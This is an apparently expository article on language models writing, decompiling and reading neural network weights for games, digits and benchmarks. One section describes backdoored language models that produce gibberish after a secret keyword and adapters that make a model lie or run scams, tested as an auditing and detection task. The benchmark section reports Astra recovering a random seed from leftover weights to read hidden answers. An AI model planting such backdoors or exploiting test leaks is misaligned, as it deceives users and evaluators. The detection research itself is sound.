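The AI company Percepta built a faster version in 2026. Percepta's own account, *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), describes a seven-layer transformer whose weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that programmers can compile C into. To add 3 and 5, the transformer receives instructions to store 3, store 5, add and output. It then generates a record of the calculation one token at a time: 3, 5, 8, output 8, halt. The transformer can read earlier tokens but not change them, so this record serves as its memory.

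Keys and queries need only two numbers each to look up what the program last stored at address i. An item stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1). Their dot product gives the score, 2ij − j², which is highest when j = i. For i = 3, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Hand-coded adders use the same formula to pick the nearest digit.

Two-number keys also make long programs practical. The keys are points in a plane, and the highest-scoring one always lies on their outer boundary, so a search of the boundary finds it without checking every earlier token. Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The transformer ran a compiled Sudoku solver and solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

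Tzamos writes that the model "learns" the interpreter, but also that compilation machinery generated its weights, so the weights were written rather than learned. Percepta describes its published code as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, which would remove the need to supply a separate program as input.

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, built a similar machine with fixed-size memory. It executes one instruction per pass through eight layers. It has 22 instructions, but only one layer performs their arithmetic, and that layer can only subtract. The earlier layers prepare its two inputs so that subtracting them gives the right result. For example, the machine copies a number by subtracting 0 from it. Turkcan checked the 8-bit subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The last layer of each pass rounds stored values within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to exactly those numbers.

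In Loom and in Percepta's transformer, the weights are more like a processor than a compiled program. The same weights can sort a list or solve a Sudoku, so even someone who fully understands them needs to read the input to know which task the network will do.

### Known networks as tests for interpretability methods

Researchers usually cannot check their interpretation of a trained network, because nobody knows the correct one. Lindner and colleagues compare this to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. With a compiled network, researchers already know the program, so they can test whether an interpretation method recovers it.

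However, compiled networks are much easier to read than trained ones. In Tracr's output, most weights are zero and each variable has its own slots, so there is no superposition. RASP also describes exact algorithms, while language models assign probabilities to many possible next words. An interpretability method might succeed on compiled networks only because they are so tidy, so Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar rather than a full validation.

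They tried to make their networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer slots. The network for counting "x" worked almost as well with six slots as with 14. With eight, it mostly gave the important variables their own slots, dropped irrelevant letters and stored the position numbers in superposition. The sorting network also stayed nearly perfect after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same values as the compiled version. The original had a separate slot for each possible target position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer reliably described the network, even though training had changed only how it read from and wrote to the residual stream.

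For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to follow known programs instead. During training, they ran a network on two inputs, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and required the output to change as the program's would after the same swap. They also swapped values in parts of the network that had no role in the program, and penalized any effect on the output. Without this penalty, those parts often took over some of the computation. The resulting weights were distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. *InterpBench* contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

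Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method called subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two. This may be partly because the researchers trained the networks to match the programs perfectly, which left very small gradients. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients. Each network performs only one task and has few features, so the collection provides little evidence of how well methods handle superposition.

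## Networks written by language models for games and digits

The compiler Tracr needs a program in a formal language to produce weights. Takehi and colleagues instead gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a video game and asked for the weights of a network that plays it well, so Astra had to invent a strategy as well as turn it into weights. It had to give all the weights in a single reply, without tools to run code, train the network or test it.

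The games came from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and scores by breaking bricks with the ball. The network's input is the board, encoded as a 10-by-10 grid with six channels, each using 1s to mark the cells that hold one kind of object. These 600 inputs feed two hidden layers of 32 units each, followed by six outputs, one for each action. The network has 20,486 weights.

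Takehi and colleagues compared Astra's networks with networks of the same architecture that they had trained by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. In PPO, a network plays many games, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. A step is one move in a game. These were the average scores:

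| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The written networks beat the shorter training runs on all three games. But they beat the longer runs only on Breakout (Honnibal, 2026, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*).

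Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9-by-9 board. This time it could use Python, but it could run the network for at most a fixed number of 128-game batches. According to Maier, the network it wrote without any batches won 54 to 55 per cent of 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks. With 50 batches, it won 81 to 84 per cent. Against a PPO network of equal size, trained on 20.5 million games, Astra's network won 26 to 43 per cent of games with no batches and 70 to 79 per cent with 50.

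The trained networks used for comparison were probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Breakout score of 679 that Rui Kong, Wu and Zhang reached in 2024 with a carefully tuned version of PPO. The set-ups may differ, but a score of 25 after 500 million steps seems to reflect poor training settings rather than a limit on what training can achieve. Maier notes that in Go the networks played without looking ahead, and nobody tested Astra's network against an established Go program. The scores show that Astra can write working networks, but they are poor evidence that writing a network works better than training one.

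Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and different tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks Claude wrote beat PPO on four of five tasks, but only when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 5 or 10 million in Kundu's full training runs. Claude also wrote a Go network without running it, and the network won 85 to 94 per cent of 128 games against each of three PPO networks. These opponents were much weaker than those in the original experiments, since the largest had trained on 0.71 million games.

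### How the Breakout network works

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and the network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. Two track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how two layers can do this. The ball moves diagonally, one cell per step, and an input channel marks the cell it has just left. Number the rows and columns from 0 to 9, with the paddle in row 9. Suppose the ball is in row 5, column 3, and came down from column 2. It is moving right, so it will reach the paddle's row four steps later in column 7. Two first-layer units compute:

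- d = ReLU(ball's column − ball's previous column)
- a = ReLU(landing column if the ball is moving right − paddle's column)

The second formula needs no geometry when the network runs. Only one cell contains the ball, so the weights from the ball's channel act as a lookup table. The weight from row 5, column 3 is simply 7, and the writer works out every other entry in advance, including those that involve bounces. If the paddle is in column 5, then d = 3 − 2 = 1 and a = 7 − 5 = 2. A second-layer unit computes

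g = ReLU(1000·d + 100·a − 1000),

which is 200, and a positive g makes the network choose "right". If the ball were moving left, d would be 0 and g would be ReLU(200 − 1000) = 0. Since a is never more than 9, the weight of 1000 makes this unit an AND: it is active only if the ball is moving right and will land to the right of the paddle. Covering both directions of the ball and both directions of the paddle takes two units like d and four like a, the same division as in Astra's network.

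The weights into Astra's second layer are also large, from 200 to 1,000, so its units are nearly always fully on or fully off. In a network with the same design trained with PPO, almost no weights are zero, the typical size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9.

Astra's network has no connection to the bricks. It only keeps the ball in play, which is enough for a high score because the ball hits bricks without being aimed.

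### Mirrored games

Breakout is famous, so Astra might have reproduced a known solution instead of deriving one. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, started a three-day replication the day after Takehi and colleagues published their results. Astra wrote three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Its Asterix networks averaged 66, a little above the original result. Its Seaquest networks averaged 26, about half the original result. Each original score came from one network, so the spread of scores in the replication is a better guide to what Astra usually produces.

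To check whether Astra was recalling the game from its training data, Goworek and colleagues made two versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. One swapped left and right, and the other turned the board upside down. A network that Astra had written for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, while networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both. Astra was therefore using the source code it received, at least for the details of the board. The strategy of moving to where the ball will land may still come from its training data.

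### Back into Python

Goworek and colleagues then separately asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to decompile the standard Breakout network. Each model received the weights, the architecture and the game's source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network, or even one layer of it, on any input. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

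Both Python programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both models described the same six units, and their descriptions matched the design notes Astra gave when it wrote the network. Even without information about the game, both models produced programs that matched the network on every possible board. They worked out from the weights that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid, and Claude identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

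A written network can be readable even if it plays badly. The two models also decompiled Breakout networks that scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs reproduced the networks' behavior, including their mistakes, in every state tested. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the network that scored 336. That network's decision units have weights of only 3 or −3, so they do not always switch fully on or off, and its program is exact only for boards that can occur in a real game. Astra's larger weights make the translation exact even for boards that cannot occur.

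### Programs came first

Maier had objected that the original experiments lacked an obvious comparison, the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues supplied it by giving each model the same prompt but asking for a Python program instead of weights. The table gives average scores for the models they could test on both games:

| Model | Released | Breakout, program | Breakout, network | Asterix, program | Asterix, network |
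|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 31.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 | 300.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 | 74.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 | 127.0 | 66.2 |

The program beat the network in every case. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could already write an excellent Breakout program but not a good network, so it knew how to play but had trouble turning that knowledge into weights. The newer models improved mainly at this step. The figures are rough because each program score comes from a single program. Claude Opus 5.5's average for Breakout networks also includes two zeros for runs in which it used up its output allowance before writing any weights.

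Reading these weights seems easier than writing them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote poor Breakout networks but decompiled Astra's network without an error in any state tested.

Goworek and colleagues suspect that the ability is a by-product of training on long coding tasks, which reward a model for breaking a plan into parts and assembling them correctly. As indirect evidence, they note that each company's older and newer models split text into tokens in the same way. A new base model often comes with a new tokenizer, so the improvement may have come from further training of the same base model. This evidence is weak because a company can keep its tokenizer when it trains a new base model.

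### Handwritten digits

Playing Breakout well takes only a few exact rules. To try a task for which nobody can write down exact rules, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a classifier of handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools or images. The classifier had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs. They tested the network on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

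| Method | Images used to set the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | about 10% |
| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | None | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | MNIST training images | 82.0% |
| Training by gradient descent | 60,000 | 96.7% |

Astra used the same plan each time. The first layer detected ink in coarse features such as strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second matched these features against several possible ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognized 74 to 86 per cent of 0s and 1s, but only 17 to 23 per cent of 9s. When the researchers asked for a classifier of digits turned by 90 degrees, Astra's networks did equally well on the turned digits (49.4 per cent) but scored only 18 to 22 per cent on upright ones, so Astra had not simply recalled a trained network.

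Goworek and colleagues take the result as a sign that written weights fall short when there is no program to compile. However, Astra also had less information than the method it was compared with. That method, which compares an image with ten averages, is itself a very simple network. If it measures squared distance, each digit's score is 2m·x − m·m, where x is the list of pixels in the image and m is the digit's average image. (The hand-coded adders use the same formula to choose the nearest digit.) The network has one layer and 7,850 weights, which are set by averaging rather than gradient descent. Its advantage over Astra's networks therefore comes from using examples of handwriting, not from a better training method or a larger architecture.

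In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave a model some of that information. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. He forbade fitting and searching. Claude had up to 50 attempts, and after each one it received the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of how often the network mistook each digit for each of the others. It never saw an image.

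Three runs ended at 91.3, 88.3 and 91.2 per cent accuracy on the test images, about what the same network reaches after 50 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent. In the best run, the first network already classified 71 per cent of the training images correctly, so feedback cannot explain the whole difference from Astra's 50 per cent. The model and the architecture also differed.

In that run, Claude began with detectors for lines at four angles and hand-drawn digit templates, then added detectors for loops and corners. It used 22 of the 50 attempts for measurements, and at attempt 31 it rebuilt the classifier from what it had measured, which brought the accuracy to 89 per cent. The table of confusions makes such measurements possible. If the weights label an image "1" whenever a certain stroke is present and "0" otherwise, the table counts how often each digit contains that stroke.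 Fifty tables hold only 5,000 numbers, but they are statistics of real handwriting. Although Claude's code contained no fitting, the procedure as a whole fitted the weights to data, with a language model choosing which statistics to collect.

Toumbourou compares the result with computer vision before deep learning, when people designed the features and trained only the last stage. He quotes Yann LeCun and colleagues, who complained in 1998 that designing features was "a daunting task which, unfortunately, must be redone for each new problem". A language model can now design features in an afternoon of attempts, but gradient descent still finds more accurate weights without anyone designing the features.

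### Twenty unpublished games

Breakout, Go and MNIST are all famous, so language models may be recalling material about them, and mirrored boards rule out only the simplest kind of recall. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, used 20 unpublished puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with tasks such as planning a route through a maze or matching objects by colour. The language models received each game's source code and some of its levels. Lehmann scored the networks they wrote on other levels, often drawn in new colours and styles.

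At first, every network had the same architecture, with 57,289 weights. It includes a small block that runs 128 times at each move, which lets it spread information across the grid, for example to find a path. Lehmann also asked for Python programs and, in a later experiment, for networks of the models' own design. The models could revise each answer up to three times after seeing how it had failed. These are the shares of attempts on new levels that succeeded:

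| Writer | Weights for the fixed network | Network of its own design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Repeating the solution to the most similar known level worked 2.5 per cent of the time, so the written networks respond to new levels. But the networks did much worse as the games got harder. Averaged over the four models, weights for the fixed network solved 89 per cent of attempts on easy games, 40 per cent on medium ones, 27 per cent on hard ones and none on the hardest game, while the programs stayed between 96 and 99 per cent.

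When Lehmann trained the same network on every level, including those used for scoring, it solved 90 per cent of the attempts. The architecture can therefore solve most attempts at these levels with suitable weights, although those weights may not express the game's general rule. When he changed the colours to a palette not used in training, the network's success rate fell to 26 per cent.

Networks trained on only the levels the language models had seen succeeded in at most 11 per cent of attempts at new levels. Even on familiar levels, one kind of trained network fell from 92 to 13 per cent when the drawing style changed, while Astra's written weights lost only one percentage point. Astra had usually given many colours the same detector, so changing the colours made little difference. As Lehmann acknowledges, this does not show that writing weights is better than learning them in general.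 The language models had source code that contained the rules, whereas the trained networks had only a few levels, which are compatible with many different rules.

Language models also described what each part of their networks did. Lehmann tested 17 predictions from these descriptions by disabling parts of five strong networks, and 14 were right. In one network, disabling the part that the language model called a flood fill (a method of marking all cells connected to a starting point) reduced the success rate from 97 per cent to zero. These descriptions are more useful than comments on ordinary code in one respect, because nobody could easily work out what the parts do from 57,289 unlabelled numbers. Readers still have to check the descriptions, since some of the predictions were wrong.

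### Training after writing

Written weights would be more useful if training could improve them. A person or a language model could supply the rules, and gradient descent could handle whatever the rules leave out. Towell and Shavlik took this approach in 1994, using logical rules to choose a network's connections and initial weights.

In Lehmann's tests it failed. He took fixed networks written by three of the models for six of the games and trained them further with PPO. Their success on new levels fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and most of the loss came by the first check, after about 16,000 steps. PPO had not learned anything harmful in that time. It had changed the weights by about a ten-thousandth of their typical size, and random changes of the same size did as much damage:

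| Change to the written weights | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random noise, one ten-millionth of typical size | 31% |
| Random noise, one ten-thousandth of typical size | 5% |
| First stage of PPO | 4% |
| Random change as large as PPO's | 6% |

Much of the damage from the smallest noise came from changing weights that had been exactly zero. When Lehmann added noise only to the nonzero weights, success fell only to 45 per cent. A zero weight is a missing connection, so even tiny noise on the zeros creates tens of thousands of new connections. The block that runs 128 times per move probably makes this worse, because an error can grow with each repetition, as in a chain of gates without clamps.

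Lehmann then asked for weights that could withstand noise. The new networks from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise as before, but lost 3 and 8 percentage points, respectively. PPO still ruined them, because its first update to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger.

Training also failed on the architectures that Astra had designed. These networks succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts with Astra's weights, but in only 1 per cent after starting from random weights and training on the known levels. Many had slopes of zero at the start of training, as networks of threshold units do. An architecture that is convenient for writing weights directly can therefore be nearly useless for training.

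These results cover one training method and come mainly from three or four games. The games reward a player only for finishing a level, which makes reinforcement learning hard. Smaller steps did less harm, and plain gradient descent with small steps kept success at 22 to 25 per cent, still about half the starting rate. Training on labelled examples, or on a game that gives points throughout, might work better.

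### A new way to make networks, or programs in network form

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimize neural network weights by reasoning about them. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this ability, describes control networks written by language models as confirmation that the models can map the meaning of language directly onto the geometry of weights, though it calls the ability immature. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a practical attempt, in which language models wrote the weights of a network that steers a real tractor.

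The evidence from games better fits a simpler account, in which the model devises an ordinary program and encodes it in weights. Kundu found that every network Claude wrote for the control tasks implements a textbook controller. In the networks that Lehmann's four main language models designed themselves, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Some units computed NOT as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and AND as a product. When Lehmann asked for Python programs under similar limits on loops and computation, the programs did better, succeeding in 91 per cent of attempts compared with 79 per cent for the networks. The networks were also slower, typically taking 36 milliseconds per move on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.8 for a Python program.

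Models also rarely succeeded at writing a network for a game they could not program. Whenever a model's first attempt at weights for the fixed network solved at least half of the new levels, its first Python program did too. Lehmann cautions that this does not prove the model derives the weights from a program, because any format harder than Python would produce the same pattern. The decompiled Breakout network is stronger evidence, since its weights correspond unit by unit to a short program.

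The rules of these experiments encourage program-like weights, which is a reason for caution. Lehmann forbade fitting and searching, and a model that must choose thousands of numbers by reasoning alone will naturally choose zeros and round values. But networks for less exact tasks look similar. Lehmann examined 21 small language-processing networks that a coding agent had written for Chandan Singh and colleagues, and found that 99 per cent of their weights were zero.

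Writing these networks was not trivial, even if they are programs. Astra started from a game's source code, which describes how the game works but not how to win it, and produced both a strategy and 20,486 weights without running either. The same model's Python code plays better, so the network is useful mainly because people can read it. The case for writing weights instead of code would be stronger for tasks like recognizing digits, where ordinary programs do badly. On digits, Claude came within about six percentage points of a trained network's accuracy by collecting statistics from 10,000 labelled images.

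## What can be read from trained weights without running them

Claude and Astra could turn the written Breakout network back into Python because its few nonzero weights followed a plan. A trained network has no such plan, and almost all its weights have small, irregular values. Takehi and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could tell what a trained network was for. They trained four networks, one each for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (getting a chicken across a road), all played on a 10-by-10 grid. For each network, Astra received the 17,253 weights as text and had to name the game in a single reply, without tools. It named all four correctly and reported 99 per cent confidence in its answer for Breakout.

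A model might get some of these right by guessing, since a limited number of famous games fit on a small grid. Shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix tests for this, because the prompt then contains the same numbers in the wrong places. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered correctly in all 12 runs with the real weights and did no better than chance with the shuffled ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks with a median confidence of 80 per cent, so a model's stated confidence is poor evidence that it has read the weights.

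Single successes can also mislead. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported that a much smaller model correctly identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, in 46 to 65 minutes each. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of four games. It was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights. At its success rates for Willison's three games, it would get all three right about one time in 19.

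### The first layer as a map

Goedecke objects that the task is easier than it sounds. Each network has 500 inputs, one for each of five channels in each grid cell, and the prompt gives the channels labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". The inputs feed 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights each link a known kind of object in a known cell to a hidden unit. For each input, Goedecke squared the 32 outgoing weights, added the squares and took the square root. This takes three lines of Python, and plotting the results on the grid gives a heatmap for each channel. In the agent's channel, the large weights form a row along the bottom for Breakout, a column for Pong, the corridors of a maze for Pac-Man and a band up the middle for Freeway.

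The heatmap is close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. If the paddle never enters a cell, the paddle input for that cell is always 0, so its weights receive no gradient and keep their small initial values. Shuffling the weights destroys this record, so the control rules out guessing but cannot show whether a model worked out what the network computes or only recognized where objects appeared.

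Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from the heatmaps. One reader disagreed, which Goedecke attributes to unfamiliarity with such toy games. He grants that calculating the heatmaps without Python is superhuman mental arithmetic, but he doesn't consider it superhuman research. Astra does seem able to form pictures from lists of numbers in general. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the colour values of a small image as plain numbers, without the image's width or any description. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

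Maier makes a similar point about a companion experiment, in which Astra named the shapes that three small image-generating networks draw. The last layer of such a network connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights already resemble a picture of the shape. Astra described outlines, although the networks draw filled shapes.

Heatmaps do not help with the middle of a network, where neither the inputs nor the outputs have labels. Takehi and colleagues removed the first and last layers of three small language models and asked Astra which attention heads copy earlier text. According to Maier, its answers matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. Honnibal points out that Astra used Python to multiply weight matrices together instead of reading raw numbers. Interpretability researchers had already published this method for finding such heads. Middle layers can therefore be read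 without running the network, at least by someone who knows what kind of mechanism to look for and how it appears in the weights.

### Three unfamiliar games

To find out whether Astra reads more than the layout of the board, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, including two they designed themselves. They asked Astra about each network three times.

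| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the "no-op" action hits a mole | Nine holes, some of them dangerous; it named the game every time | It thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that patrols the bottom row and shoots at it | The asteroid moves down and sideways past hazards to a goal on the bottom row, and "up" has no effect | The ship fires the hazards; it called the game Frogger every time |
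| A shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots | The layout, including the single row | In two of three runs, that "up" and "down" fire; in all three, that a missed shot comes back round the screen |

Astra was reading these particular networks rather than recalling the games. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with a hundredth of the training, used only six of the nine holes. Astra described only those six and mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

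Some of what Astra missed is not in the weights. The network only scores each action, and the game's program determines what the action does. The weights determine when "no-op" scores highest, but a reader has to infer from this that "no-op" hits a mole. Astra made a similar inference in one run on the shooter game. It noticed that the player never leaves its row although the weights for "up" and "down" are strong, and concluded with 64 per cent confidence that these actions fire at targets. The test is harder than a real audit in this respect, because an auditor would usually know what the system's actions do. But Goworek and colleagues are right that an audit needs to establish what a network will do, and a map of the board is not enough to establish this.

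### Poisoned language models

Goworek and colleagues also trained two language models of 190 million parameters, one of them on data that taught it to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. They gave Astra both sets of weights as text files and told it that one model was poisoned. Astra, which could not run code, picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the model was instead poisoned by extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, a score that guessing would match or beat 17 per cent of the time.

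In a harder test, Astra compared adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. It distinguished an adapter that made the model lie or run scams from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than chance when the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger.

Astra never found the keyword or described what an altered model did. In the ten successful runs, its evidence was a handful of rare tokens whose input weights looked untouched in the clean model but trained in the poisoned one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. As in the heatmaps, the changed weights showed which inputs had occurred in training, but not what the network did with them. The comparison also required a clean model, which an auditor may not have.

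### A benchmark with 1,461 networks and puzzles

Four games and a few language models are a small sample. Until recently, systems that worked on weights were mostly networks trained for the purpose. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews that field. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a much larger test for general-purpose language models. Its 210 tasks cover ten operations on small networks, including reading, repairing, merging and compressing them. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks, for a total of 1,461 scored instances.

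Astra could write Python programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train anything or fit an answer to a network's outputs. It could run a network at most 50 times. It passed 1,218 instances, or 83 per cent. The results depended heavily on what determines the correct answer:

| What determines the correct answer | Instances passed |
|---|---|
| The weights and the task's instructions alone | 448 of 448 |
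| The weights and a stated assumption about the data or the fault | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights, and most of those also depended on unseen data. The other two came from a task that supplied no weights. The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about trained networks, because most of those 448 instances used networks that the researchers had written with a program. Every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used learned weights, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of learned weights from that of unseen data. The unseen data seem to matter more, since with learned weights Astra failed 6 per cent of instances that did not depend on unseen data and 31 per cent of those that did.

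### Why the missing data matter

A network's weights determine its output for every possible input, but not which inputs it will receive. In a small example from Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, a classifier computes two features of a photograph, h₁ and h₂. The correct breed's score is h₁, and a rival breed's is h₂ + 1. An edit to the weights changes the correct breed's score to 2h₁ − 2h₂.

| Features (h₁, h₂) | Correct breed, before | Correct breed, after | Rival |
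|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (3, 1.8) | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The edit corrects the answer for the first photograph but makes the answer for the second wrong. Whether it improves the classifier depends on which kind of photograph is more common, and knowing every weight is not enough to determine that.

Astra did well at predicting whether an edit would make a classifier better or worse at recognizing one breed. It judged all ten edits correctly in each of 30 instances, although some of those answers may have relied on regularities in how the researchers generated the edits. It did badly at predicting whether a repair would bring a damaged classifier within eight percentage points of its original accuracy, getting all ten verdicts right in only 2 of 40 attempts. The gap may arise because the size of an effect depends more on the photographs than its direction does, but the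 two tasks also used different networks, so the comparison is not controlled.

Trained networks sometimes store useful facts about their data. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of cat and dog breeds to photographs with some colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. The first layer stored the variance of each filter's output over the training images. Suppose one filter reads red and has variance 4, another reads green and has variance 1, and a third adds the two and has variance 7. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, so the covariance of red and green is (7 − 4 − 1)/2 = 1. Dividing this by red's variance gives 1/4, so if green is missing, the best linear guess is green's average plus a quarter of the difference between red and red's average. The real problem had 78 unknown variances and covariances, and the 96 filters gave enough equations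 to find them. Astra wrote the resulting guesses into the first layer and passed 49 of 50 instances.

Such traces can also reveal answers by accident. In one task, the researchers shuffled a classifier's outputs and asked which of 12 breeds each output stood for. Astra passed four of five instances of an early version, in which some weights still had their random initial values. Astra could use these values to work out the seed of the random-number generator, recreate the network's starting point and read off the hidden answers. After the researchers rebuilt the task, Astra passed none of five. In a later set of ten networks with no outputs named in advance, it identified 49 of 120 outputs, compared with about 10 expected from guessing, but it identified all 12 in only one network.

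### Counting without running

Astra's work on a network of clocks shows how much weights alone can settle. The network has 23 ReLU units connected in loops, and the task is to say after exactly how many steps each of its four outputs repeats. Two units can form a clock with a period of three steps:

- new r = ReLU(r + 1 − 3p)
- new p = ReLU(r − 3p)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
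| r | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unit p pulses at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on. Astra first rescaled the network's units until every weight was a whole number, which made the clocks and their periods visible. It then worked out when pulses from different clocks coincide. A clock that pulses at steps 1, 5, 9, … and another that pulses at 3, 9, 15, … coincide at step 9 and every 12 steps after that. If the second clock pulsed at 2, 8, 14, … instead, they would never coincide, because the first pulses only at odd steps and the second only at even ones. A unit that waits for both pulses would then never fire, but running the network could show only that it had not fired so far.

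In one of the networks, two clocks with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincide every 16,264 steps. Each coincidence advances a chain of four counters, which multiply that period by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after 26,966,815,349,760 steps, but a permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra solved all 20 instances without running any of the networks.

### An average where a maximum was better

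In another task, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a 20-breed classifier, without any photographs, so that it recognized ten pairs of look-alike breeds instead. The last layer has a row of weights for each breed, which it multiplies by the features of the image. For each pair, Astra used the average of the two rows or a similar blend, and all ten attempts failed.

Suppose the classifier recognizes one breed by dark ears and the other by stripes, with rows (6, 0) and (0, 6). A photograph with dark ears and no stripes has features (1, 0), so the two breeds originally score 6 and 0. The average row, (3, 3), gives a score of only 3, so another class with a score of 4 would now win. Averaging always lowers the higher of the two scores by half the difference between them, so the drop is largest when the classifier separated the two breeds most clearly.

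Taking the larger weight in each position gives the row (6, 6), which scores 6. The features are never negative because they come out of a ReLU, so this row always scores at least as high as the better of the two old rows. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the features are never negative, Astra found the rule itself and also passed on eight.

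Even the better rule can give wrong answers. If a picture of a third breed has features (0.5, 0.5), each old row gives it a score of 3, but the new row gives it 6, which may be higher than the correct answer's score. Again, how often that happens depends on the photographs.

Astra submitted all ten of its layers without testing them, although it could have run them on images it made itself. Among the instances that depended on unseen data, it failed 41 per cent when it never ran a network and 20 per cent when it did. The two groups contained different tasks, so running the network may not explain the lower failure rate. Test images can also be misleading. In a task that involved merging two classifiers, Astra kept the wrong units because its own images activated some that were not useful on real photographs.

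### What a newer model could do

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if someone had shown that a permitted method could solve that instance. In several groups of tasks where Astra often failed, programs of 2 to about 40 lines solve many of the instances, so the missing data did not make these tasks impossible. A solver can use its 50 runs, statistics stored in the network and general knowledge about photographs. Astra also missed 149 instances that nobody has shown a permitted method can solve. Counting those as failures would lower its overall score from 83 to 76 per cent.

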